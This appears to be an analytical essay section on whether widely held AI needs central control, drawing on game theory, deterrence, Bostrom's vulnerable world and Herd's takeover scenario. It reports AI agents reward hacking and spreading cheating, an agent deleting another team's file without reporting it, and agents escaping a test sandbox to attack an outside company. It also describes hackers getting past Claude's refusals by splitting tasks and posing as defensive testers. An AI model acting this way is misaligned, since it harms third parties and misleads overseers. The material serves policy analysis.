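Like states, the holders of sufficiently powerful AI would have no police above them. The intermediate world has a hundred top systems, and we assume here that each does what its holder wants and can make itself more intelligent. Any holder could do terrible damage, but the hope is that the other ninety-nine would stop that holder and that none would have more than perhaps a fifth of the total power.

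Herd expects such a world to break down. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he imagines a holder telling its AI to hide, build robot factories underground or away from Earth, use them to become more intelligent, and attack once it has weapons nobody else can match. He thinks whoever does this first will probably win, because setting off explosions by surprise is easier than stopping them.

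Herd compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, because they can punish cheating in later rounds. In Herd's scenario, the holders play only once, since the losers may be dead or permanently powerless. He also fears that the worst person will attack first, because decent people will hesitate to order an attack.

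The number of holders matters a great deal to this argument. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each holder has one chance in a thousand of making a successful attack in any given year, independently of the others. With a hundred holders, the chance that somebody succeeds is about 10% in the first year and 63% within ten years. With nine holders, it is about 1% and 9%. Herd notes that the nuclear stand-off has lasted so far with only nine participants, and he thinks a handful of AI holders could survive too, but not indefinitely.

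The simplest reply is that ninety-nine holders are much stronger than one. If all start equal, a hidden attacker has to become ninety-nine times as strong as any single rival before it outweighs the rest together, which it can never do if it grows no faster than they do. If it doubled its power every month while the others doubled theirs every two months, it would need about thirteen months. After six months it would be eight times as strong as any one of them but still have less than a tenth of their combined power, so they could stop it if they found it then.

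The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast an AI can improve while hiding. A holder in hiding cannot openly buy chips, sell services or recruit researchers, which should slow it down. One commenter on Herd's essay suggested that an alliance committed to the interests of all humanity could attract more support than people who struck out alone, and could win if lone developers found it hard to keep up. Herd's scenario instead requires rapid growth from a small, secret base. If that were possible, the ninety-nine would probably have to watch every factory and computer on Earth. Herd considers such surveillance and hopes encryption might preserve some privacy, but does not know whether it could.

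Herd doubts that the first holder will carry out a "pivotal act", an action that stops anyone else from building comparable AI, because it would be difficult and dangerous. But he also thinks the first to attack will probably win. Another commenter saw a tension between these views, because if a surprise attack works that well, the first holder could use one to stop everybody else. Herd replied that the same capabilities do allow both a surprise attack and a pivotal act, but that scrupulous holders may delay until somebody worse acts. He later came to think the first holders probably would try to stop the spread, even at some risk. If so, the hundred-holder world may never come about, because fear of it would lead someone to impose central control first.

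Another reply is that the holders would bargain. War destroys things that both sides value, so if they agree on who would win, the loser can concede in advance and both will be better off. They might even merge their AIs into one system that pursued all their aims, weighted by each holder's power before the merger. But each holder would need to know what the others' AIs could do and trust the others to keep the agreement. And if a surprise attack could win almost everything, a holder ready to launch one would have little reason to accept less. A complete merger would also be a form of central control, because a single system acting for all hundred holders would be in charge of everything.

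The political scientist James Fearon has modelled a simpler choice, in which rival states can either build up arms or fight. They either arm until an attack is no longer worthwhile or fight at the outset because building up to that point would cost too much. A stable build-up is more likely when technology favours defence and when neither state cares much about gaining territory. By this reasoning, a hundred holders who mostly wanted to be left alone would have a reasonable chance of avoiding a fight if defence were cheap. Herd assumes that defence won't be cheap and that at least one holder will want everything.

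### Brin's rival AIs

The science-fiction writer David Brin thinks rivalry between AIs could be a source of safety. On his blog, he describes three futures he considers clichés. In one, companies control their AIs like feudal lords; in another, governments try to keep up through regulation; and in the third, AIs copy themselves until nobody controls them. Brin (2026) would rather have many types of AI, different enough to check on each other, hold each other accountable and prevent any of them from becoming a monolith.

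*The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights* gives an early version of the idea. Nobody can find all their own delusions, but critics and rivals can force people to notice some of them. In an essay for Imagining the Digital Future, Brin says lawyers, businesses and scientists already compete in this way. An AI that could easily fool a human inspector might find it much harder to fool another AI that would gain by exposing it.

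People can hold an AI to account only if they know which AI did what, and that is hard to tell when software can copy itself or act under many names. Brin argued in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that each AI should have an individual identity. Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026) describes an interview about his book *AIlien Minds* (2026) in which he called for a unique digital licence for every AI agent and for "white hat" AIs that would fight malicious ones on people's behalf.

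But Brin's human examples depend on more than rivalry. Lawyers argue in front of a judge, businesses can sue each other, and the loser usually survives to try again. A hundred holders with no court above them would have none of these protections. Even the licences would need somebody to issue them and punish people who did without. Whoever did this would need far less power than a central controller, but more than anyone has in a purely distributed world. Someone could still run an open-weight model privately without a licence. Other agents could refuse to do business with it, which would shut it out of ordinary commerce but not stop it from attacking.

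The AIs might also be less diverse than they looked. Many open models are modified versions of Qwen, and models built from the same base may share the same blind spots. Still, the main alternative to rivalry is agreement, and Brin has a good reason to doubt that it would work. In an extract from his book in Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, he says the 1975 moratorium on some genetic engineering succeeded when the important researchers were few, knew each other and were open about their work. If AI were widely distributed, its holders would be numerous, would not know each other and would not be open about their work.

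### What deterrence needs

Parties without a court above them can still restrain each other through fear of retaliation. Jervis explains that nuclear states cannot protect their cities, but a state that is attacked can still destroy the attacker's cities. This has much the same effect as an advantage for defence. Both sides can be safe at once, neither gains by striking first, and the cost is modest. When Jervis wrote, the United States was spending less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack. Deterrence works only if enough of the victim's weapons survive the attack and the victim knows who launched it.

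Fearon, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that nuclear states' weapons will survive even against an attacker with much better AI. A threatened state could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. The attacker could never properly test a plan that had to destroy everything at once. This is a strong argument that the first government with powerful AI could not safely conquer the rest. It applies less to the companies and individuals among the hundred holders, because they would have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

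Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. It could start a war even if it was wrong about the rival's AI. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about what each side can do, and suggests that faster and more open development might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners.

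More parties make it harder to work out who attacked. If there are only two powers, the victim can usually guess. With a hundred holders, the victim would have ninety-nine suspects, and an attacker could try to frame someone else and start a war between two of its rivals. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, notes that a large missile strike would be obvious but that a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination might stay secret. If victims identify only one attacker in ten, the punishment has to do the attacker more than ten times as much harm as the attack did it good, and if they identify one in fifty, more than fifty times as much. Mueller therefore recommends investing in ways to trace attacks, which strengthen deterrence without threatening anybody. He adds that an attack small enough to hide may also achieve less.

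Fearon worries more about terrorists and other small groups that might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Such a group has no cities to threaten, and its members may not mind dying, so the threat of retaliation that restrains nuclear states does little to deter them. It deters careless people even less, because someone who switches off a safeguard to save time doesn't expect to hurt anyone.

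## Why safeguards chosen separately come out too weak

Premise 2 of the case for a central controller is that safeguards come out too weak when holders choose them separately. This has several possible causes, each calling for a different remedy. One is externalities. Another is that holders are also in danger from other people's AI, and their own safeguards may not reduce that danger.

### When one party's protection depends on everyone else's

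In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. The bag holding it had already flown from Malta to Frankfurt and on to London, and neither Frankfurt nor London inspected it. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, use the case to show how one airline's safety depends on what other airlines do. When they wrote, every airline except El Al loaded transferred bags without checking them, so an airline that paid to screen its own passengers' bags could still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

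Their model has *n* identical parties, each of which either buys protection or doesn't. It uses four other quantities:

- *c* is the cost of protection.
- *L* is the loss a party suffers if disaster strikes it.
- *p* is the probability that an unprotected party brings disaster on itself.
- *q* is the probability that an unprotected party passes disaster on to a particular other party.

Protection reduces *p* to zero but does nothing about disasters that come from other parties. A second disaster does no further damage.

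Suppose one of two parties is deciding whether to buy protection. If the other party is protected, buying protection saves *pL*, so it is worth buying when *c* is less than *pL*. If the other party is unprotected, the first party pays *c* for protection and still expects to lose *qL*. Without protection, it expects to lose *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, because a disaster from outside only matters if the party hasn't already had one of its own. Protection is then worth buying only if *c* is less than *pL*(1 − *q*).

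In a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others, each further unprotected party multiplies the limit by another (1 − *q*). If none of the other *n* − 1 parties protects itself, protection is worth buying only if

*c* < *pL*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1)

The last factor is the chance that none of the others passes on a disaster. If one of them does, the party loses *L* anyway and has wasted its money.

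Suppose many companies use AI agents to handle their email, and each can pay for monitoring that stops outsiders from hijacking its agent. An unmonitored company has a one-in-ten chance of a hijacking that costs it $1,000, so *pL* is $100. Because agents trust the messages they receive from partners, each hijacking has a one-in-ten chance of spreading to any given partner, so *q* is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

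| Other companies, all unprotected | Most that protection is worth to one company | What each company expects to lose if nobody buys protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99 | $109 |
| 10 | $90 | $186 |
| 100 | $37 | $671 |
| 1,000 | less than 1 cent | almost $1,000 |

As the number of companies grows, protecting all of them becomes more valuable, but protecting just one becomes less so.

With a hundred other companies, the outcome depends on the price of protection. Below $37, every company buys it whatever the others do. Between $37 and $100, there are two equilibria, one where every company buys and one where none does. At $50, for example, a company will buy only if it expects the others to, and if none buys, each expects to lose $671. Between $100 and $671, the companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where none will buy even if all the others do, although all would be better off if everybody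 bought.

Separate choices don't always lead to weak protection. When there are two equilibria, the good one lasts once people reach it. In an example from Wharton Magazine's *At Risk*, once every flat in an apartment house has sprinklers, nobody has a reason to take theirs out.

The steep fall in the table also depends on one unprotected party being able to harm everybody. A bomb explodes only once, so as the number of airlines grows, a dangerous bag is less likely to end up on any particular one, and the most that screening is worth to an airline stays at about $99. With vaccines that give complete protection, the incentive is reversed. If everyone else is vaccinated, you can't catch the disease from them and have little reason to get the vaccine yourself, so Kunreuther and Heal expect some people to get it and others not to.

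AI can cause both kinds of harm. A self-copying program that an AI wrote could reach every vulnerable computer, like the virus in the model, while an AI-assisted fraud usually has a limited number of victims.

In the model, protection does its owner some good, which is too optimistic for some AI safeguards. Monitoring that stops an agent from deleting its user's files protects that user, but a trained refusal to help make a poison protects the user very little. For a safeguard like that, *p* is close to zero, so a selfish user won't pay for it even if everyone else does. Kunreuther and Heal cite a milder case, LoJack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars. It deters car theft in general because thieves can't tell which cars have it. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt estimated that an extra LoJack in a high-crime area brought society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost, but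 that owners received less than a tenth of those benefits.

### Contagion between AI agents

Experiments give some idea of how easily one party's AI can lead another's to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested 20,111 AI agents running on six frontier models. The agents could see each other's work, and Vaid counted how many cheated to pass an automatic check, which researchers call reward hacking. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

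The 44% is not an estimate of *q*, because *q* also includes the chance that the neighbour goes wrong in the first place. The agents were also collaborating, and agents that belong to strangers may see less of each other's work. But the results suggest that an agent could pass its company's tests alone and still pick up bad behaviour from someone else's agent.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, apply similar reasoning to finance. They model a population of AI agents that can infect one another and find that parties deciding separately spend too little on prevention, such as removing an agent's ability to take a catastrophic action at all. The shortfall is proportional to "systemic reach", meaning how far trouble at one party can spread. They think only prevention works against irreversible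 harm, because detection comes too late. Their numbers are illustrative, so the result gives the direction of the error but not its size.

The proposed remedy is for regulators to limit how far everyone depends on any one AI model, because agents that share a model can all fail at once. This doesn't clearly favour a central controller, which could meet the requirement by licensing several different models but would make the problem worse if it put everyone on the same one.

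### Cutting safety to finish first

Kunreuther and Heal's parties only want to avoid losses, but AI developers also want to beat each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A high *µ* means capability matters more than risk-taking.

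A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

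*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. When *µ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A team without rivals would have no reason to cut safety at all. Halving the enmity removes the danger for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. In the first example, the chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. This is a reason to doubt Kreps's suggestion that more open development might be safer, especially now that public benchmarks show developers roughly where they stand. But the model leaves out how information can help build trust, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make agreements harder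 to reach.

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster but can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this situation, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

These results support having fewer builders more than they support restricting users. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Someone who downloads a finished AI system isn't competing to build the first one, so a world with three frontier developers and billions of users has three competing teams (*n* = 3). The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, any of which could make a disaster or a reckless reputation worse for the winner.

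### When the most optimistic party decides

Well-meaning people can also be too incautious as a group. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes several parties who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take a step that affects the others. If each acts on its own judgement, somebody will take the step too often, because only one party has to overestimate the benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the person who values an item most wins it and so may well pay too much.

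Publishing a model's weights is a step of this kind, because one developer can do it for everybody and nobody can undo it. Suppose that publishing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and each developer with such a model has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. With one developer, the chance of publication is 5%. With ten who judge independently, it is 40%, and with a hundred it is over 99%.

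Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a party that could act alone gives weight to what the others think. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the idea that acting alone is usually harmful, and notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else. Requiring everyone's consent can block useful releases. If ten developers each had a veto and a 5% chance of wrongly judging a useful release harmful, they would block it 40% of the time.

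The problem comes from letting any one party decide for all, and a central controller is only one way to prevent that. A controller with the same 5% chance of error would wrongly publish one in 20 harmful models. Nine developers deciding by majority vote would wrongly publish about one in 30,000 if their errors were independent. Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they would often be wrong together, and voting would help less. Still, the curse is a better argument for deciding jointly than for letting one party decide.

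### How many people have to be careless

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished between protection that depends on the weakest contribution, on the best one, and on the sum of them all. On a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own land, the sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest, so one careless resident can get the whole island flooded. If several batteries defend a city against a single missile, one good shot is enough. Clean air depends on everyone's combined efforts, so it takes many careless people to pollute it.

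Engineered pathogens would be a weakest-link danger if a single person could make one with AI. If that person had a model that didn't refuse, refusals by a million other models wouldn't help. Kunreuther and Heal describe a financial equivalent, the collapse of Barings, a British bank destroyed by one trader in its Singapore branch.

Hirshleifer was fairly hopeful about weakest-link problems. A resident who lets the wall crumble floods their own land too, so each has a reason to keep up with the others. People are more tempted to leave the work to someone else when only the best effort counts. But this assumes that everyone wants to prevent the harm. Someone who wants to release a pathogen doesn't, and among billions of people some won't understand the danger. Once one person's safeguards are gone, improving everyone else's does nothing to prevent this kind of harm.

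A society could greatly reduce everyday accidents and nuisances even if some people's AI agents lacked safeguards, because the total harm is mostly the sum of what each person's agents cause. If nine people in ten had safeguards that stopped their agents from sending spam or deleting other people's files, there would be roughly a tenth as much of this harm, assuming the remaining people were no worse than average.

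Finding flaws in software is closer to a best-shot problem, because only one capable defender has to find a flaw and write a patch. Defenders are tempted to wait for someone else to pay for the search. Each user then decides separately whether to install the patch, and one unpatched computer can let an attacker into a whole network.

Premise 2 therefore matters most if premise 3 is also true. Fairly good safeguards on most systems may be enough unless a single holder can do vast harm, in which case the main danger remains even if safeguards are very good on average.

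### How much safeguards differ today

Developers already sell models that behave very differently. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each of 20 models faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

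OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%, but the two worst were closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Small differences may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%.

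Gray Swan's results on deliberate misuse are more relevant to premise 2. In a public contest in November, participants tried to get 24 models to break their safeguards. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least. If each attempt were independent, ten tries would succeed about 3% of the time against the most resistant model and about 70% against the least, so a person looking for harmful help would benefit from trying several models.

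All these figures describe models as developers supply them. They don't show how many users pick a model because its safeguards are weak, switch off the safeguards of a good model, or add monitoring to a bad one. A high cheating rate may also come from poor training that the developer would gladly fix. The tests show that the safest model available can be far safer than the worst, so people can choose badly, but not whether they do.

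### Customers, courts and insurers

Customers have good reason to avoid an agent that cheats, because it leaves them with unfinished work and missing files. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the leading companies do not seem to have got ahead by neglecting safety. Faisal quotes Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter, who told TechCrunch that buyers want to know there is "reasonable alignment in there by default".

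But buyers can reward only what they can see. UK AISI uses an automatic monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the results as a minimum because the monitor may miss some cases. An ordinary customer would presumably miss more. Independent tests like Gray Swan's help, although Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks.

Customers also have less reason to care about harm to strangers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Developers still pay for some safeguards that mainly protect outsiders. On Gray Swan's benchmark for biological weapons, a single attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 2.9% of the time and past Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2% of the time. That effort might come from concern for reputation, fear of regulation or conscience,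 but probably not from demand by ordinary customers.

Making people pay for the harm they cause would give them a stronger reason to prevent it. In Kunreuther and Heal's two-party model, full liability raises the most a party would pay for protection from *pL* to (*p* + *q*)*L*, or from $100 to $110 in the email example. The effect grows with the number of possible victims. If a hundred other companies were all protected, one unprotected company would cause them $1,000 in expected losses. Under full liability, protection would be worth $1,100 to that company, so it would buy protection at $300, which it would never do if it counted only its own losses.

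In practice, victims have to prove who caused the damage. After Lockerbie, investigators needed many months to find out where the bomb came from. Courts may also limit what a careless party owes. Kunreuther and Heal cite a New York ruling that a person who negligently starts a fire must compensate the owner of the first building it burns, but not the owners of buildings it spreads to.

A bigger problem is that most individuals couldn't pay for a catastrophe. A hobbyist with $50,000 in savings might run an AI that has a one in 10,000 chance each year of doing a billion dollars of damage. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, but the hobbyist can lose only $50,000, so the expected payment is $5 a year. Liability alone would justify spending no more than that on safeguards.

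Compulsory insurance could close this gap. An insurer that had to cover the full $1 billion in damage would charge the hobbyist at least $100,000 a year. If a safeguard made the accident a thousand times less likely, the expected damage would fall to $100 a year and the premium could fall with it, giving the hobbyist a strong financial reason to install the safeguard. The insurer would need some way to check that the safeguard stayed on, because insured people may become careless.

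Ordinary insurance, which covers a party's own losses whoever caused them, does less. An insurer that covers only one airline can't offer the full discount for screening, since bombs may still arrive from other airlines. A single insurer for all the airlines could require them all to screen and reduce each premium by the full *pL*. Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag (2002), in a policy paper also called *Interdependent Security*, argue for combining insurance with regulation and outside inspections. This would set safeguards for everyone without deciding who may use the technology.

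When there are two equilibria, a fairly small fine can be enough to move everyone to the safer one. Suppose none of the 101 companies in the email example is protected and protection costs $50. Protection is then worth only $37 to each company, so a $14 fine for going without would make it worth buying. Once every company had bought protection, nobody would pay the fine, and each would have spent $50 to avoid an expected loss of $671.

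The companies might also all protect themselves without a fine if enough of them did so first. Heal and Kunreuther, in *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, look for the smallest group that would lead everyone else to protect themselves by doing so first. In this example the group is 32 of the 101 companies, because each remaining company would then face only 68 unprotected others, and protection would be worth slightly more than $50 to it. An industry association could assemble such a group, and its members could refuse to deal with outsiders, as airlines could refuse bags from carriers that don't screen them.

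This becomes much harder as the number of parties grows. With 1,001 companies and the same *q*, protection is still worthwhile for a company only if at most 68 others are unprotected, so 932 companies would have to protect themselves first. With eight billion holders, all but 69 would have to. The true requirement would be less extreme, because most pairs of people are much less likely to infect each other than these companies are, but voluntary agreement still works better among dozens of parties than among billions.

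A few providers set the safeguards for more than a billion users of hosted AI. Common standards among those providers could cover nearly all ordinary users, including people who never think about safeguards and keep the defaults. But someone who runs an open-weight model privately can remove its default safeguards, and insurers and inspectors may not know that person exists. If 1% of a billion users did this, ten million people would be outside the system. That might be tolerable for harms that add up across users, but any one of those ten million people could cause a weakest-link harm.

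## Whether one person with AI could cause a catastrophe

A few people running AI without safeguards would cause a catastrophe only if one of them could do vast harm, as premise 3 claims. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how such a danger could come from any technology. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

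### Easy nukes

Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and some glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. If a government had closed the physics departments, the people it forced out would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. After a few cities had blown up, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, and in his pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

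In reality, a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. Alexander's fable of a bomb made from car parts depends on somebody building it carelessly, while Bostrom's story requires only a few people who want to use one.

His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes enough to leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

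- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

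Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (now 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. His remedies are far stronger policing and global governance.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- **Easy mass destruction (Type-1).** So many people can cause destruction that the apocalyptic residual is bound to include some of them, as with easy nukes.
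- **Dangerous incentives for the powerful (Type-2a).** An example is a nuclear first strike that would leave the enemy unable to retaliate.
- **Small harms that add up (Type-2b).** Bostrom's example is a much worse version of global warming, in which each person gains by contributing a little to a disaster.
- **Hidden danger (Type-0).** People adopt a technology because they have underestimated its risk. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15.

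How easy mass destruction has to be for Premise 3 to hold depends on how much damage each attack does. Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb of a few kilotons that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. He thinks this might not be enough to devastate civilisation, because most cities would probably escape. But if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he would expect the end of civilisation within a few years. Only one group would have to succeed, and both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

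Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) he doubted that technology is making it steadily easier for individuals and small groups to cause mass destruction.

### The arithmetic of rare malice

Suppose eight billion people have capable AI and one in 100 million is both willing and able to attempt a catastrophe. That makes 80 people. If each has a 1% chance of succeeding in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that all 80 fail is 0.99^80, or about 45%. The chance of at least one disaster in the year is therefore about 55%. For *m* such people with a success rate of *p*, it is

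1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

The table shows what happens when the inputs change by a factor of ten.

| People willing and able | Chance that each succeeds in a year | Chance of disaster in one year | Chance of disaster in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 800 | 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 1% | 7.7% | 55% |
| 80 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 80 | 0.1% | 7.7% | 55% |
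| 8 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.7% |

The number of malicious people with the AI could fall from 80 to 8 because malice was ten times rarer or because only 800 million people had access. Either way, the world would face about the same risk over ten years as it previously faced in one. For a 90% chance of getting through a century without a disaster, the expected number of disasters would have to fall from 0.8 a year to about 0.001, a cut of roughly 760 times. No single measure is likely to achieve that, but making access, malice and success each about nine times rarer would be enough.

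These inputs are invented, and treating the attempts as independent probably exaggerates the danger. Attackers would use the same few models and face the same obstacles, so they might nearly all fail together. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI gives them no useful help and every attempt fails, and a 10% chance that it raises each person's success rate to 10% a year. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of disaster in the first year is 10% instead of 55%, and the cumulative chance hardly rises after that.

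"Willing and able" also combines two separate conditions. Perhaps one person in a million is willing, and only one in a hundred of those is able. If AI made all of them able, there would be 8,000 potential attackers instead of 80, without anyone becoming more malicious. Much of the dispute over premise 3 is about how far AI can give willing people the ability to attack.

The time needed to reach Bostrom's threshold also depends on how many people each success kills. If each killed a million, it would take 1,200 successes, or about 1,500 years at 0.8 a year. A single pathogen that killed 1.2 billion people would reach the threshold at once.

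### Herd's argument

Herd's argument that obedient AI could still lead to disaster has five steps:

1. The first AGIs will probably obey whoever runs them. Developers like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average, and an AI that follows instructions is probably easier to build and correct than one that acts on good values of its own.
2. The first holders probably won't stop everyone else from building AGI. They would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world for new ones, which might fail or start a nuclear war.
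3. AGIs that can improve themselves will therefore spread.
4. Sooner or later, somebody will order one to hide, improve itself and take over.
5. That attack will probably succeed. It might use drones against rival holders and their data centres, or faked messages that set off a nuclear exchange.

The last step is closest to premise 3. One commenter thought biotechnology came closest to Herd's description, but was much less convinced that attackers have such a large advantage in other fields. Another pointed out that the number of nuclear states has grown without a nuclear war, and thought each new nuclear state strengthened deterrence.

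Several commenters hoped the AIs themselves would prevent a disaster. One argued that every holder would have a superhuman adviser, which would warn against a fight for total control if it was likely to end in disaster, and would propose cooperation. This should restrain ambitious people who want to live, but not someone who wants the disaster. Another commenter suggested that a coalition could simply tell its AIs to do the right thing. But as a further commenter noted, people can easily retrain an open-weight model that has good values so that it just obeys, so the worst holder's AI might not have good values. Yet another expected people to hand over power to AIs gradually, with no war between holders.

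Herd later added that none of the suggestions seemed workable to him. His remaining hope is that the danger will be obvious to the first people who talk to a superhuman AI. They would then declare a worldwide moratorium on building and spreading AGI, and share the benefits so that other governments agreed to it. They would enforce the moratorium with their own AI, using as little force as possible. They would also use that AI to work out how to build one with good values, and put it in charge before a ruthless person seized control. During the moratorium, those people would be a central controller.

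Herd imagines an attacker with an AI far more capable than any people have today, one that can design new weapons and run secret factories. Present evidence can show how far AI already extends what a small number of attackers can do, but it can't settle whether Herd is right.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts on about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, a few of which succeeded. Anthropic was highly confident that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

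The group chose the targets and built a framework that directed Claude. To get past Claude's trained refusals, they split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude then explored the targets' systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and that people had to make perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made things up, such as passwords that didn't exist.

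If people did only 10–20% of the work, one person could in principle do what used to take five to ten. But this group was state-sponsored and still mostly failed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the group's tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, and that its operators had to check the AI's results by hand. The AI-run campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched systems. These cases are good evidence that AI saves attackers labour, but they only weakly support the idea that a lone attacker could cause a catastrophe.

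AI has improved a great deal since then, and even the open-weight Kimi K3 once took over an undefended simulated network on its own. In September 2026, Anthropic said that even people acting alone could now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. The company was presenting *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations it had disrupted over the previous eight months and covers only Anthropic's own models.

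### How much AI helps novices in biology

A single successful attack could do the most damage in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

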